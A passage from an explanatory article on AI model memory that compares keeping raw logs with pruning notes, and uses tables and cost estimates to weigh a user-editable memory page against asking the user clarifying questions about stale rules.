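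This is a good argument for keeping the raw log, but the notes were about a game rather than a user. The game log showed where the building was, but a calendar assistant's log may not show why the user declined a meeting. Fable 5's way of pruning is also less safe for user rules. If Fable 5 discards a note about its money, it can look at the screen again, but an assistant that discards the evidence for a rule may be unable to recover it.

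### How far a memory page can replace questions

A memory page works much better for correcting some kinds of wrong rule than others. The table shows what a user could do about the rule "no meetings before 10:00".

| Why the rule is wrong for the 9:00 call | What the user can do on the page |
|---|---|
| Mistaken inference | Delete it, if it appears there and they realise that it is wrong |
| Changed preference | Correct it, if they look at the page after the change |
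| Exception | Nothing, because the rule is right |
| Boundary case | Probably nothing, because the rule looks right until an overseas client asks |

Only a question about the call itself would help with the last two. For the others, a page can take less of the user's time than questions do. In the earlier example, the assistant uses a rule once a month, the rule has a 1% chance of changing each month, and each wrong use loses the user 20 minutes. If a question takes one minute and the assistant asks every three months or so, questions and mistakes together take about 0.63 minutes a month.

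Reading one line on a page might take only six seconds. The table gives the totals for this one rule, assuming the user always spots a stale rule when they read it.

| How often the user reads the page | Minutes lost per month |
|---|---|
| Every month | 0.20 |
| Every six months | 0.62 |
| Every year | 1.21 |

A user who reads the page twice a year therefore does about as well as one who answers the questions. If the user reading the page misses a stale rule half the time, they have to read the page about every two months to do as well.

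Hindustan Times reports that many users don't know about the newer memory controls or never check them. A stale rule keeps wasting these users' time until the assistant asks about it or something goes visibly wrong. Illingworth's forgotten instruction stayed in force for months because he didn't think to read his memory file.
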